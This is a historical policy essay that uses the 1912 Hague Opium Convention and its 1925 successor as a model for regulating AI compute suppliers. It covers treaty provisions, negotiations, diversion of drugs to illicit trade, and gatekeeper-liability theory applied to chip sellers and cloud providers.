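# The Hague Opium Convention as a model for regulating AI compute suppliers

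## What is the difference between regulating suppliers and regulating use?

The International Opium Convention, which twelve governments signed at The Hague in January 1912, was the first international treaty on drug control. Most of its rules applied to the people who made, imported, exported and sold drugs, though it also covered the production of raw opium and the smoking of opium. Governments that want to influence artificial intelligence (AI) can likewise regulate either the people and companies that use AI or the companies that sell AI chips and rent out computing power. The second approach is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models.

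Supplier control regulates those who make, import, export, sell or rent out a good. Use control regulates who may possess the good or what they may do with it. Licences for morphine factories and export licences for AI chips are examples of supplier control, while bans on smoking opium and on faking a politician's voice with AI are examples of use control. The two can overlap, as when a law lets pharmacists sell morphine only on prescription. Such a law binds the seller, but its purpose is to determine who may have the drug.

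### The drug trade around 1910

Opium is the dried sap of the opium poppy. Growers sold it raw, and merchants or state monopolies processed part of it into "prepared" opium for smoking. Factories extracted morphine from opium and made heroin from the morphine. Other factories made cocaine from coca leaves. Morphine, heroin, cocaine and similar factory products are the "manufactured drugs" of the treaties.

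World opium output was about 41,600 metric tons in 1906/07, according to *This day in history the Shanghai Opium Commission 1909* (2009), a centenary article from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. China grew 85 per cent of it, India 12 per cent and Persia 1.5 per cent. China was also the largest importer, at 3,300 tons. India was the largest exporter, followed by Hong Kong and Singapore, which mostly re-exported opium from elsewhere. These figures imply that imports were less than a tenth of the opium available in China. They are rough, and critics of the agency regard much of the period's information about China as slanted, but on any reading China was both a very large producer and the main importer.

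Colonial governments were suppliers themselves, and some of the governments that later negotiated the rules had a large financial stake in the trade. British India drew 14 per cent of its state income from its opium monopoly in 1880, and some island states that served as redistribution centres drew as much as half, according to UNODC's *A Century of International Drug Control* (2010).

*Resilient Drug Economy and Politicised Control* (Huang, 2023) uses Chinese customs returns to show that morphine reached China mainly from Britain and Germany between 1908 and 1913. Medical missionaries had introduced it in the 1870s as a cure for opium craving. A Chinese physician complained that by 1917 a labourer could satisfy a craving for four or five cents. Huang also cites the historian Terry Parssinen's estimate that British makers sold roughly 11,000 kilograms a year into the non-medical market, mostly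 in China, in the peacetime years between 1911 and 1920.

Unlike opium, cocaine was made from a raw material that came mostly from Peru until about 1900. Coca had been growing on Java, then a Dutch colony, since 1875, but manufacturers rejected the leaf because it yielded little cocaine directly. They began to accept it in the 1890s, after German chemists found a way to convert its other alkaloids into cocaine. Java later overtook Peru and Bolivia as an exporter, according to the historian Pieters in *Java Coca and the Dutch Narcotics Industry*. A factory that opened in Amsterdam in 1900 sold its first cocaine on contract to a member of a German cartel. World cocaine consumption was tiny compared with that of opium, at perhaps 15 tonnes in 1910.

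In February 1909, delegates from thirteen countries met in Shanghai as the International Opium Commission. The United States had pushed for the meeting, and most of the colonial powers came only because the delegates would only be advising their governments. In one of its nonbinding recommendations, the commission called it undesirable to ship drugs into a country that had outlawed their use. UNODC ranks an earlier agreement between Britain and China as the most important reform of the period. Under that agreement, Britain would phase out its opium sales to China, and China would eliminate its own poppy fields, between 1908 and 1917.

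The United States then called a conference at The Hague to turn the Shanghai resolutions into binding law. Britain agreed to attend only if the conference would also place strict limits on the manufacture of and trade in morphine and cocaine. The British Government's *Report of the British Delegates to the International Opium Conference* (1912) argues that governments should control manufacture and distribution because smugglers had easily evaded the laws India and China had passed to keep the two drugs out. Inspecting a factory is much easier than finding a packet of white powder in a ship's cargo.

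### The AI compute chain

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training uses data to set those numbers, and inference runs the finished model to get answers or actions. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, 2024). Training and inference look different from outside the building because a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

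The chain begins with the makers of chipmaking equipment, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use this equipment to make chips designed by companies such as Nvidia. Server makers build the chips into machines. Data centre operators and cloud companies buy the machines and rent out their computing power, which makes them compute providers. Model developers own their computing power or rent it. Deployment means putting a trained model to work, for the developer's own staff or for others. A bank that runs its helpline on a model is a deployer, and a customer who contacts the helpline is a user. One company can hold several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out compute, develops models and offers them to the public.

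Many developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Once the weights are published, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

Measuring how much compute a country or company has also requires a unit. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and an "H100-equivalent" figure is the number of H100s that would supply a given amount of computing power. Ten thousand chips, each twice as fast as an H100, make 20,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with one another.

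### How the two chains correspond

| Drug trade around 1910 | AI compute chain | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poppy and coca growers | Makers of chipmaking equipment | Growers supply an ingredient, equipment makers a tool |
| Morphine and cocaine factories | Chip designers and chip factories | The factory drug is ready to take; a chip does nothing until somebody runs software on it |
| Exporters, wholesalers and state monopolies | Server makers, chip sellers and compute providers | A wholesaler parts with the drug; a compute provider keeps the chip |
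| Doctors, pharmacists and opium shops | Model developers and deployers | Developers make a new product, the model |
| Patients, smokers and other consumers | Users of AI | The harm often falls on somebody other than the user |

The comparison between drugs and chips is loose, mainly because a drug is used up when someone consumes it, which is also when it does its harm. If deliveries stop, the stock runs down. A chip can be reused for years, so a government that halts sales limits how much computing power a buyer can add but leaves the buyer with everything already installed. Chips are more like factory equipment, or a chemical ingredient such as acetic anhydride, which turns morphine into heroin but which nobody takes as a drug. The AI counterpart of the drug, if there is one, is the model or what the model does. Unlike morphine, a model can be copied at almost no cost.

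In one respect, supplier control is stronger for rented compute than it ever was for drugs. A morphine maker who sold to a dishonest wholesaler could refuse the next order but could not recover the first. A compute provider keeps the chips in its own building and can cut a customer off in the middle of a job.

### Gatekeepers

The general theory behind supplier control comes from the law of corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who could have stopped a wrong but neither committed it nor chiefly profited from it. The standard case is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. His term "gatekeeper liability" covers private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as morphine wholesalers and cloud companies can.

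Supplier control is attractive because it gives the state fewer people to watch. Huang recounts that in the 1910s grocery stores in Henan province sold "lung-nourishing" pills, a sample of which turned out to contain heroin and cocaine. No police force could follow every buyer, but few factories made such drugs in bulk. A company with a data centre is also easy to find and has enough money to be worth suing, whereas *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes individual wrongdoers on the internet as hard to find and probably too poor to be worth suing. Suppliers also keep sales records, but these help only if regulators have the legal power to see them. When the British government collected statistics for the Hague conference, the country's principal morphine makers refused to reveal how much they produced, according to a Foreign Office official's letter (Campbell (1911),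 in *Foreign Office to India Office*).

Kraakman did not think these advantages were enough. In Zittrain's summary, gatekeeper duties make sense under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. The gatekeepers lack sufficient reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else the wrongdoers might shop.
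4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

For AI, the first condition rules out supplier control for many problems. Heim and colleagues, who favour compute governance, call it "often a blunt tool" that acts well upstream of the harm. They think penalties after the fact suit many AI problems, especially inappropriate use. They reserve controls in advance for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as a catastrophe or a grave threat to national security. So even these advocates do not propose supplier control as a general substitute for use control.

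The second condition is easy to meet, since a seller of morphine or chips earns money on every sale, including harmful ones. Drug control ran into trouble with the third early on. According to the British Government report, the French and Portuguese delegations warned a week into the Hague conference that countries outside the agreement would take over any trade the participants gave up. This is called displacement, where production or trade moves to places or products that the rules do not cover.

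The cost of detection depends on what the law requires of the gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished several roles. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to watch and influence what the client does. A compute provider can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply by using know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. To act as a chaperone, it would have to understand the customer's work roughly as well as a company's lawyer does, and most compute providers do not.

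However, regulating suppliers also burdens lawful users. China's rules of 1909 and 1910 allowed imports of morphine and cocaine only for medical purposes and gave practitioners of Western medicine privileged access. Huang notes that Chinese practitioners objected. The equivalent worries about compute are that private or commercial data could leak and that regulators and a few large companies could gain too much power. Heim and colleagues would limit identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing for AI, which would spare nearly all consumers.

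Suppliers may also not know where their goods end up. British exporters sent 15 ounces of morphine to China in 1911 and 58,352 ounces to Japan, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1915). By 1914 the shipments to Japan had reached 352,130 ounces, or about ten tonnes, against 2,329 ounces to China. Chinese customs recorded Japan as the main source of morphine in 1914 and 1915, when Japanese manufacture was still at an early stage, which suggests that a fair part of the British morphine went on to China. That would be diversion, the passing of goods from the licensed trade to buyers whom the rules exclude. The export figures don't show it because they record only the first destination.

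Suppliers may also prefer not to know what their customers are doing. Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend on money from the clients they are supposed to police, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Tuch's more basic objection is that defenders of gatekeeper liability must show that combining it with direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which Tuch doubts anyone can easily do. Tuch still supports a proposal, modelled on money-laundering law, to require gatekeepers to report suspicions early. Such a duty is harder to evade by ignoring signs of wrongdoing.

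There is also a democratic objection. A firm that decides who may obtain a good is doing something close to a public job, but nobody holds it to the standards of public service, as Laidlaw (2010) observes of internet companies in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*.

Finally, there may no longer be a gatekeeper to regulate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, and that the newest programs often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. Similarly, someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer they already own no longer depends on a supplier who could refuse them.

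## What did the Hague Convention require, and did it leave cultivation and use alone?

The twelve governments at The Hague agreed to control raw opium, phase out prepared opium, and confine morphine, cocaine and heroin to medical and legitimate purposes. The Convention's text, published in English translation in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), contains several duties on use and one on the production of raw opium. Most of these duties are vague, and none obliges a government to punish users. Short accounts of the Convention often state that it left use and cultivation unregulated, which is only partly true.

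### Raw opium and prepared opium

The Convention counts opium as raw if it has been processed only as much as packing and transport require, and its definition of prepared opium includes the dross left after smoking. According to the British Government report, these definitions follow a distinction India had always made between opium for eating and opium for smoking.

Article 1 required governments to have effective laws controlling the production and distribution of raw opium. The next four articles covered international trade. Governments had to limit the number of ports and towns through which raw opium could pass, admit only authorised importers and exporters, and make exporters mark any package above five kilograms. Article 3 went furthest by obliging exporting countries to stop shipments to any country that had banned raw opium imports, and to control shipments to any country that restricted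 them. Persia, which grew opium, signed with a reservation against the first of these duties.

Two stronger proposals failed. The British delegation wanted governments to notify one another of every consignment of raw opium, but withdrew the idea after critics called it unworkable as a general rule. The Persian delegate wanted authorities to destroy any prepared opium they found in transit. The British and French delegates objected that this would mean searching ships, and the conference voted the proposal down.

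The Convention aimed to abolish prepared opium. Article 6 called for the "gradual and effective suppression" of its manufacture, domestic trade and use, with allowance for each country's circumstances. Article 7 banned imports outright and exports as soon as each country was ready. In the meantime, exporters needed special authorisation and could not ship to countries that forbade the product. The Convention set no deadline for any of these measures. The British and Chinese delegates had reworded the export clause to overcome opposition from Portugal, whose colony of Macao was a port of export.

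### Morphine, cocaine and heroin

The rules on manufactured drugs are the closest to modern supplier control. Article 10 obliged governments to "use their best endeavours" to control everyone who made, imported, sold, distributed or exported morphine and cocaine, along with the buildings where they worked. It names three measures:

- Governments should confine manufacture to licensed premises, or else find out where the factories were and keep a register of them.
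- Makers and traders should hold a licence, or else declare their business to the authorities.
- Makers and traders should record in their books the quantities they made, imported, sold and exported. Governments could exempt medical prescriptions and sales by authorised chemists.

The books did not have to name customers, so an official who read them could learn how much morphine a wholesaler had sold but not who had bought it. The Convention also did not expressly give officials a right to read the books.

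Article 11 was firmer, requiring governments to take measures to prohibit the delivery of these drugs within their borders to anyone without authorisation. But each country decided whom to authorise, so the rule was only as strict as national law. Article 12 called on governments to use their best endeavours to restrict imports to authorised persons.

Article 13 required governments to use their best endeavours to ensure that the drugs were exported only to consignees who held a licence or permit under the importing country's laws. An importing government could send exporting governments lists of its licence holders. This resembles a know-your-customer check carried out by the customer's own government. The article had two large gaps. It covered only exports to other parties to the Convention, so a manufacturer could ship to an outside country without breaching it. It also set no limit on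 quantity, so a licensed importer could order any amount.

Article 14 applied these rules to medicinal opium, to heroin, and to preparations with more than 0.2 per cent morphine, 0.1 per cent cocaine or 0.1 per cent heroin. Many of the "anti-opium remedies" then on sale in China exceeded these thresholds. Wu Lien-teh, a physician in the Chinese delegation, presented analyses showing that nearly all the remedies tested contained opium or morphine, including some whose sellers guaranteed they contained neither. But because the thresholds were based on concentration, the rules did not cover a preparation with 0.19 per cent morphine, however much of it a company sold.

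The article also extended the rules to new derivatives of morphine and cocaine, and to other opium alkaloids, if research showed them to be similarly harmful. This was sensible because chemists kept finding new products, and a manufacturer could otherwise have escaped control by altering the molecule. But the Convention did not say who would decide when the evidence was good enough.

Finally, Article 21 required governments to send one another their drug laws and trade statistics through the Dutch foreign ministry.

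### Duties on cultivation and use

Article 1 required governments to control the production of raw opium. This duty reached growers at least indirectly, because producing opium involves growing poppies and collecting their sap. The article set no limits on land or output, and it exempted countries that already had laws on the subject. The British delegation had proposed the article, and in the debate Sir William Meyer, a senior official from Madras, presented a paper arguing that India already followed its principle. On Britain's own reading, India, the largest exporter, had little or nothing new to do. The convention put no duties on coca growers and mentions the coca leaf only in its definition of cocaine.

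The United States' draft programme included limits on poppy growing, to stop new countries from taking it up as India and China cut back. The Convention contains no such rule against displacement. The British delegates had instructions to refuse any resolution on how India regulated the production and use of opium at home.

The duties on use are easier to find. Article 6 required governments to suppress the manufacture, sale and use of prepared opium, the form used for smoking. Article 9 required them to pass pharmacy laws confining the manufacture, sale and use of morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes", and to help one another prevent any other use. This duty is firm, although the Convention does not define "legitimate".

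Article 17, the most concrete, obliged the foreign powers that governed settlements and leased territories in China to restrict opium smoking there. They had to close opium dens at the same pace as the Chinese government and forbid the use of opium in brothels and places of entertainment. This was plainly a control on use, though it applied to a small area. Article 20 required governments only to "examine the possibility" of making illegal possession a crime, so a government could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

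The Convention did not confine raw opium to medical use. Millions of Indians ate opium, and Meyer's paper quoted the Indian government's view that prohibition was impossible. Under the Convention, people could still eat raw opium for pleasure, but the government had promised to prevent them from using morphine for pleasure.

The Convention regulated use as well as suppliers, which matters for anyone who takes it as a model for regulating compute. For manufactured drugs, Article 9 set a limit on use, and the duties on factories and traders were means of enforcing it.

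### What the Convention left out

The Convention's most important omission was a limit on quantity. Sir William Collins, a British delegate and doctor, told the conference that the world made far more opium and morphine than medicine required. But the Convention let licensed factories produce any amount and did not require governments to estimate how much their patients needed. The first treaty to limit the quantity manufactured came in 1931.

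The Convention also did not require governments to punish users or control the tools of drug use. The American delegation suggested extending the licence system to instruments for injecting morphine and cocaine, but the German delegation objected that doctors had no separate instruments for these drugs. Collins agreed, and the proposal went no further. Regulators of AI chips face a similar difficulty, because the same chip can be used for harmless and harmful work.

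The Convention also lacked a supervisory body. The United States had proposed an international commission to carry out whatever the conference agreed, but Britain refused to discuss it. The Dutch foreign ministry collected ratifications and passed on laws and statistics but had no power to check them. If disputes arose, the Dutch government could invite the parties to another conference.

In December 1920 the Assembly of the League of Nations told the League's staff to gather information. It also created an advisory committee, with seats for the governments most involved in the opium trade. The Dutch member had directed the opium service in the Dutch Indies, so some of the supervision fell to people who had run the business.

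### How "shall require" became "best endeavours"

The rules on morphine and cocaine started out much stronger. The British delegates arrived with a detailed scheme, and the table shows how it changed over about six weeks.

| Subject | British proposal | Draft of December 1911 | Text signed in January 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and traders | Licence, with penalties for trading without one | Licence | Licence or a declaration to the authorities |
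| Factories | No separate rule | Designated premises only | Licensed premises, or a register of premises |
| Books | Every transaction, with names and addresses, open to inspection | Every transaction | Quantities |
| Exports | To any country, but only if it certified that the consignee could import the drugs | To other parties, only if the consignee held an import licence | As in the draft |
| Force of these duties | Binding | Binding | Best endeavours |

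Britain made the first cuts to its proposals in private meetings with the German delegates, before the proposals reached the full conference. Germany had a near-monopoly on cocaine manufacture, and its delegates first responded that foreign countries should tighten their own police and customs controls. They argued that twelve governments could not set themselves up as regulators of trade for the whole world. Britain gave up the certificate for exports to outside countries and an explicit duty on customs officers to hold suspicious imports. It could more easily accept losing the names, inspections and penalties, because each country could still add them in its own laws. The conference adopted the resulting articles unanimously.

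Over the Christmas break the German delegates consulted their government in Berlin and returned with amendments, for which they gave a constitutional reason. In the German Empire these matters belonged mostly to the individual states, several of which controlled dangerous industries by requiring notification instead of licences. The delegates said the imperial parliament was unlikely to ratify articles that overrode the states. This explains the option of a declaration, but it less obviously explains the weaker duty on exports.

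Under the first German wording, governments would "take care, as far as possible" to control the trade. The British delegates negotiated the stronger French *s'efforceront*, which became "shall use their best endeavours", and insisted that the options list licensing before notification. They still disliked the result, and the foreign secretary, Grey (1912), warned in *Sir Edward Grey to Sir A. Johnstone, The Hague* that the amendments would "greatly diminish utility of convention". He authorised the delegates to accept them only if they could not reach agreement otherwise.

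Grey also made it a condition that each country announce, before a fixed date, exactly how far it could enforce the restrictions, and that any country could recall the conference if it found the others' measures inadequate. Article 24 met this condition only in part. It provides for a later agreement on when national laws would take effect and for a conference if problems arose, but it does not require advance announcements. The softened articles passed on first reading with seven votes in favour and four abstentions. A German delegate assured the conference that the changes were only verbal, and the British delegates replied that they hoped Germany would apply the articles as if nothing had changed.

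The conference dropped codeine, another drug made from opium, in a similar way. Its scientific members had included codeine in the draft, with a threshold of 0.4 per cent. Germany moved to delete it, arguing that there was no evidence of addiction. The British, American and Chinese delegations replied that codeine abuse did occur, though it was less widely recognised, and the motion failed by eight votes to two. Germany tried again on 19 January, four days before the signing, and said it could not vote for the clause on new derivatives if codeine stayed in. Most delegations abstained, largely because their scientific members were absent, and the deletion passed for the sake of unanimity. Germany also secured the requirement that research showing a new drug to be harmful must be "generally recognised", so a reluctant government could dispute whether the research met that test.

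Commercial secrecy weakened the statistics too. The conference had agreed to supplement customs figures with the sales registers of licensed traders. Germany then pointed out that one firm held so much of the heroin trade that national totals would reveal its business, and the conference went back to a general duty to exchange trade statistics. Germany also put on record its view that governments did not have to apply the import and export rules to carriers and shippers, or to check goods at the frontier or through customs.

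These concessions kept the main cocaine manufacturer in the negotiations. The British Government report defends them on the ground that refusing them risked losing the chapter on morphine and cocaine altogether. That may well be right, but the concessions seriously weakened the Convention, because a government that made little effort to control its exporters was now hard to accuse of breaking it.

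### Why the Convention took so long to come into force

Fear that trade would move to countries outside the Convention shaped the rules on ratification. Turkey was an important producer of raw opium, and Bolivia and Peru grew coca, but none of the three was represented. An early plan would have let ratification begin once six governments were ready. After Christmas the German delegation proposed that no government should ratify until every other country in Europe and the Americas had joined. Collins objected that this could delay the Convention indefinitely. But the British government was also cautious, because its Board of Trade did not want restrictions to start before Britain knew how far other countries would go.

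Under the compromise, the Netherlands would first invite 34 more countries to sign. If any of them had not signed by the end of 1912, the signatories would meet to discuss whether to ratify anyway. The Convention would take effect three months after the last signatory had ratified. Governments then had six months to draft the necessary laws, and would agree separately on when the laws should start. Any one signatory could therefore delay the Convention for all the others by failing to ratify.

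Governments were slow to sign the convention. In 1912 the Swiss government replied that its help would be almost worthless, and in July 1913 a second conference at The Hague resolved to tell the Swiss that they were mistaken. By March 1914, 30 of the 34 governments had signed, all except Austria-Hungary, Greece, Serbia and Turkey.

A third conference found a way around the rule in June 1914. If some signatories had not ratified by the end of the year, those that had could bring the Convention into force among themselves by signing a special protocol. War broke out weeks later. The United States, China and the Netherlands signed the protocol on 11 February 1915, and Honduras and Norway followed that year. Britain had ratified in July 1914 but did not sign the protocol, and Germany had not ratified. Britain and Germany, which had supplied most of China's morphine before the war, therefore had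 no obligations under the Convention during it.

The peace settlement broke the deadlock. Under Article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles, any country that ratified the peace treaty also counted as having ratified the Opium Convention and signed the protocol, and had twelve months to pass the necessary laws. The treaties with Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary and Turkey contained similar clauses. Germany thus accepted the Convention as part of the peace, as did victorious countries that had put off ratifying it. Bolivia and Peru joined the same way.

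This history explains why sources give three different years for the Convention's entry into force:

- **1915** is when the first countries brought it into force among themselves. UNODC's *The 1912 Hague International Opium Convention* (2009) counts five countries at this stage, which fits the signatures on the protocol by September.
- **1919** is the year of the Treaty of Versailles. Krimpedia's *Internationales Opium-Abkommen*, an entry in a German criminology wiki, quotes the United Nations treaty collection as giving both 11 February 1915 and 28 June 1919, the day of the treaty's signature.
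- **1920** is when the Treaty of Versailles itself took effect. Verdragenbank's *International Opium Convention*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives 10 January 1920 for Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

1920 is the most useful date for when the Convention could first restrain the major drug exporters. Signing the peace treaty did not bind anyone to the Convention, because Article 295 depended on ratification. Even in 1920, governments still had a year to pass their laws.

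By May 1921 the Convention was fully binding on 38 states, according to the list published by His Majesty's Stationery Office. Turkey and Persia, which both grew opium, were not among them. The peace treaty that would have brought Turkey in never took effect, and Turkey did not join until 1933. Persia had signed in 1912, but Verdragenbank lists no ratification.

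## What happened to the drug trade under the Convention and its successors?

Licensed European factories went on supplying the illicit drug trade for about ten years after the Convention took effect in 1920. Two treaties signed in 1925 and 1931 then brought licensed output down to roughly what doctors needed. Some manufacturers switched to drugs the treaties did not list or moved to countries that had not joined, and secret factories took over part of the business. The supply of heroin almost certainly fell in some countries, notably Egypt. The records are too poor to show whether it fell worldwide, mainly because nobody measured what happened in China.

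### Licensed factories and the illicit trade up to 1924

British morphine still reached East Asia during the First World War, but how much is unclear. According to Inglis's *The Forbidden Game*, Britain recorded exporting about 4 tonnes of morphine to Japan between 1916 and 1920, while Japan recorded importing about 47 tonnes from Britain. In 1918 and 1919, Britain recorded no exports and Japan recorded 5.7 tonnes of imports. The League of Nations' opium committee never found a satisfactory explanation for the discrepancy.

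Inglis is hostile to the League and makes some mistakes, such as claiming it never set up the supervisory board the 1925 treaty called for. The Japanese figures may also be wrong. They show nearly 19 tonnes arriving in 1917, about a third more than Britain had exported to all the Eastern countries in 1914. But the Convention made nobody responsible for comparing countries' records, so a gap of more than 40 tonnes could build up before anyone had to explain it.

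The opium committee began work in 1921 with very little data. Renborg (1964), a former official in the League's secretariat, writes that international trade was then the main source of the illicit traffic. Legal factories in western and central Europe constantly exported morphine, heroin and cocaine, and nobody controlled where the drugs went.

The figures governments sent to Geneva support this. Governments reported how much their factories made and estimated how much of each drug their own country needed. The League of Nations' *Summary of the Information Received from the Governments* (1924) contains both figures, and for heroin they differed widely.

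| Country and year | Heroin made (kg) | Recorded exports (kg) | Estimated yearly need (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1922 | 1,140 | 907 | 40 |
| Britain, 1922 | 899 | 738 | 131 |
| Switzerland, 1921 | 774 | Not given | 174 |

Germany and Britain exported most of the heroin they made, and medical demand abroad seems too small to account for it. The League's published heroin estimates for 22 countries and groups of colonies total about 950 kg a year, but Germany and Britain together exported 1,645 kg in 1922. The estimates leave out the United States, Japan and France, though the United States made its own heroin, and Japan had already imported or made 3,937 kg in 1921.

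The British figures also show that the Convention was weakest on exports. About 160 kg of heroin remained in Britain after exports, close to the estimated need of 131 kg, so domestic licensing may have been working quite well. The other 738 kg left through the recorded export trade, where the Convention required only best endeavours.

The pattern for morphine was similar. Japan imported or made almost 11 tonnes in 1921, while the 22 available estimates of morphine need, from places including Britain, Germany, Italy and India, total less than 6 tonnes. Some of Japan's morphine was raw material for heroin and codeine, so the comparison is rough. Japan's recorded supply then dropped to 2.4 tonnes in 1922. Japanese firms may have bought and made less morphine, or they may have reported less.

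Other countries' returns had large gaps. France reported exporting 15.1 tonnes of morphine between 1920 and 1923 and importing 7 tonnes, but did not report how much it manufactured. Switzerland imported 881 kg of cocaine in 1921, made another 732 kg, recorded no exports and reported consuming 255 kg. More than 1,300 kg had therefore either stayed in Swiss warehouses or gone somewhere unrecorded.

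The estimates of need are also somewhat suspect. Switzerland's estimate for heroin was nearly 70 times Germany's per head of population. Medical need can't have differed that much, so at least one government had either an unusual view of medical need or an interest in a high estimate.

Opinions of the Convention in 1925 were mostly poor. The American political scientist Raymond Buell judged that year that it had had little effect. The preamble to its 1925 successor, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs* (1928), credits it with "results of great value" but adds that contraband and abuse "still continue on a great scale". Diplomats drafting a successor had good reason to be polite about the original, so the criticism is probably better evidence than the praise.

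The Convention had some effect on national law. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2008* credits it with giving impetus to the Harrison Act, the foundation of American drug law. But UNODC also describes how the war changed governments' views, as they faced rising drug use at home and wanted to conserve morphine for medical use. Britain and Germany tightened their controls before the Convention bound them. Canada introduced licensing in late 1919 and told the League that legal imports had since fallen greatly, while smugglers still brought in large quantities.

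### How the 1925 Geneva Convention worked

The League called a new conference in Geneva in 1924. The American delegation wanted to limit both opium growing and drug manufacture to medical and scientific needs. When the conference would not agree, the Americans left, and the Chinese delegation followed. The remaining governments signed a treaty that focused on international trade.

The International Opium Convention signed at Geneva in 1925 imposed firm duties where the 1912 convention had asked governments only for their "best endeavours". Governments now had to license factories and traders and limit manufactured drugs to medical and scientific purposes. The treaty's main addition was to require an import certificate and an export authorisation for every shipment, a system Britain had introduced during the First World War. The exporting government could not authorise a shipment until it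 had seen the import certificate, which showed that the importing government approved the purchase. The League of Nations' opium committee had been recommending this system for several years, and some countries adopted certificates before the treaty, including Finland in January 1923.

Suppose a wholesaler in Prague wanted to buy 50 kg of morphine from a factory in London. This would have been an ordinary transaction, since Czechoslovakia made no morphine and imported 216 kg of it in 1923. Under the treaty it would go as follows:

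1. The wholesaler applies to the Czechoslovak ministry in charge of drugs. If the ministry approves, it issues an import authorisation that names both firms, the quantity and a deadline. It also issues the import certificate, which declares that the morphine is solely for medicinal or scientific use.
2. The wholesaler sends the certificate to London, and the factory presents it to the British government with a request to export.
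3. The British government issues an export authorisation that quotes the certificate's number and date. One copy travels with the morphine, and the government sends another to Prague.
4. The ship unloads in Hamburg, where German officials must see the copy before the morphine can continue. Nobody may redirect it to Shanghai, say, unless Germany issues a special certificate, for which it first needs an import certificate from the Chinese government.
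5. When the morphine arrives, the Czechoslovak government writes the amount received on the export authorisation and returns it to London. If nothing arrives, it returns the document once the deadline has passed.
6. Within four weeks of the end of the quarter, both governments report their drug trade, country by country, to the Permanent Central Opium Board in Geneva. Britain should report 50 kg exported to Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia should report 50 kg imported from Britain.

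A dishonest exporter could no longer divert drugs by writing a false destination on the customs form, because the government there had to confirm the order in advance and the delivery afterwards. If 20 kg disappeared on the way, the British government would learn about it from the returned document, and the Board could find the same gap in the quarterly figures. Such a system would have revealed the wartime discrepancy between Britain and Japan within months.

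The League's Council appointed the Board's eight members for their expertise, and they could not hold posts that made them directly dependent on their governments. If drugs were piling up in a country, or it seemed likely to become a centre of the illicit trade, the Board could ask it for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Board could alert every member government, recommend that they stop exporting drugs to that country, and publish a report. It could do this even to countries outside the treaty. Governments could refuse to follow the recommendation, but they had to tell the Board or take the matter to the League's Council.

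According to UNODC, the original 1924 plan would have let the Board set the total amount of drugs that factories made each year and challenge any government whose estimate looked too high. The final treaty asked governments to estimate their import needs, but these estimates were only a non-binding guide for the Board, so a licensed factory could still make any amount.

The system had other weaknesses. A certificate was only as reliable as the ministry that issued it. British India recognised this in 1925, when it announced that it would stop opium exports to any centre of the illicit trade (Macao was the obvious example), even if the buyer had a valid certificate. The treaty's trade rules also applied to dealings with countries outside it only "so far as the circumstances permit". The Board could not question purchases that a government said were for its own purposes.

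Firms could also use the transit trade to keep shipments out of a government's records. Inglis describes a Dutch firm, Naarden, that ordered huge consignments from abroad, including more than 1,500 kg of heroin from a Swiss company, and sent them on to other countries. Naarden described them as goods in transit, so the Dutch government did not have to include them in its returns.

The treaty took effect only in September 1928. The League's secretariat later analysed the trade statistics for 1925 to 1929 and concluded that at least 100 tonnes of drugs, an average of 20 tonnes a year, had gone from countries with licensed factories to unknown destinations. Renborg calls this a very conservative estimate, and it could hardly have been complete, because some governments' returns left out entire factories.

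Renborg writes that the new controls "quickly proved entirely effective" against the illicit trade. That seems too generous given what he goes on to describe, but licensed exports from western Europe did shrink. In 1933 the opium committee reported that these sources were drying up rapidly. It based this on the view of Stuart Fuller, the American representative, who was known for publicly criticising negligent governments and so was unlikely to flatter European ones.

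### Drugs that were not on the list

Some manufacturers got around the 1925 treaty by changing the product. Heroin is an ester of morphine, made by attaching groups from an acid to the morphine molecule. Other acids give other esters with much the same effect. The treaty named morphine and heroin but not these other esters, so factories began making large amounts of benzoylmorphine, which had no medical advantage over heroin and which a buyer could easily turn back into morphine.

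The 1912 Convention covered new derivatives but named nobody to decide which ones counted. The 1925 treaty set out a procedure for deciding, but it was very slow. The League's Health Committee had to consult an international public health office in Paris and then make a recommendation. The League's Council passed this on to governments, and each could accept or ignore it. *Esters of Morphine* (1953), an article in the United Nations' drug control bulletin, estimates that it took at least a year and a half just to reach a recommendation.

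In 1928 someone shipped six tonnes of benzoylmorphine to Dairen, a Japanese-controlled port in north-east China. The authorities seized 1,350 kg, and the rest got through. The Board estimated that about 12 tonnes of morphine entered the illicit trade as esters in 1929. The League's secretariat put the total for 1925 to 1929 at about 36 tonnes, which may include small amounts of other unlisted drugs. Those 36 tonnes may overlap with the 100 tonnes that went to unknown destinations, so adding the two figures could count some of the drugs twice.

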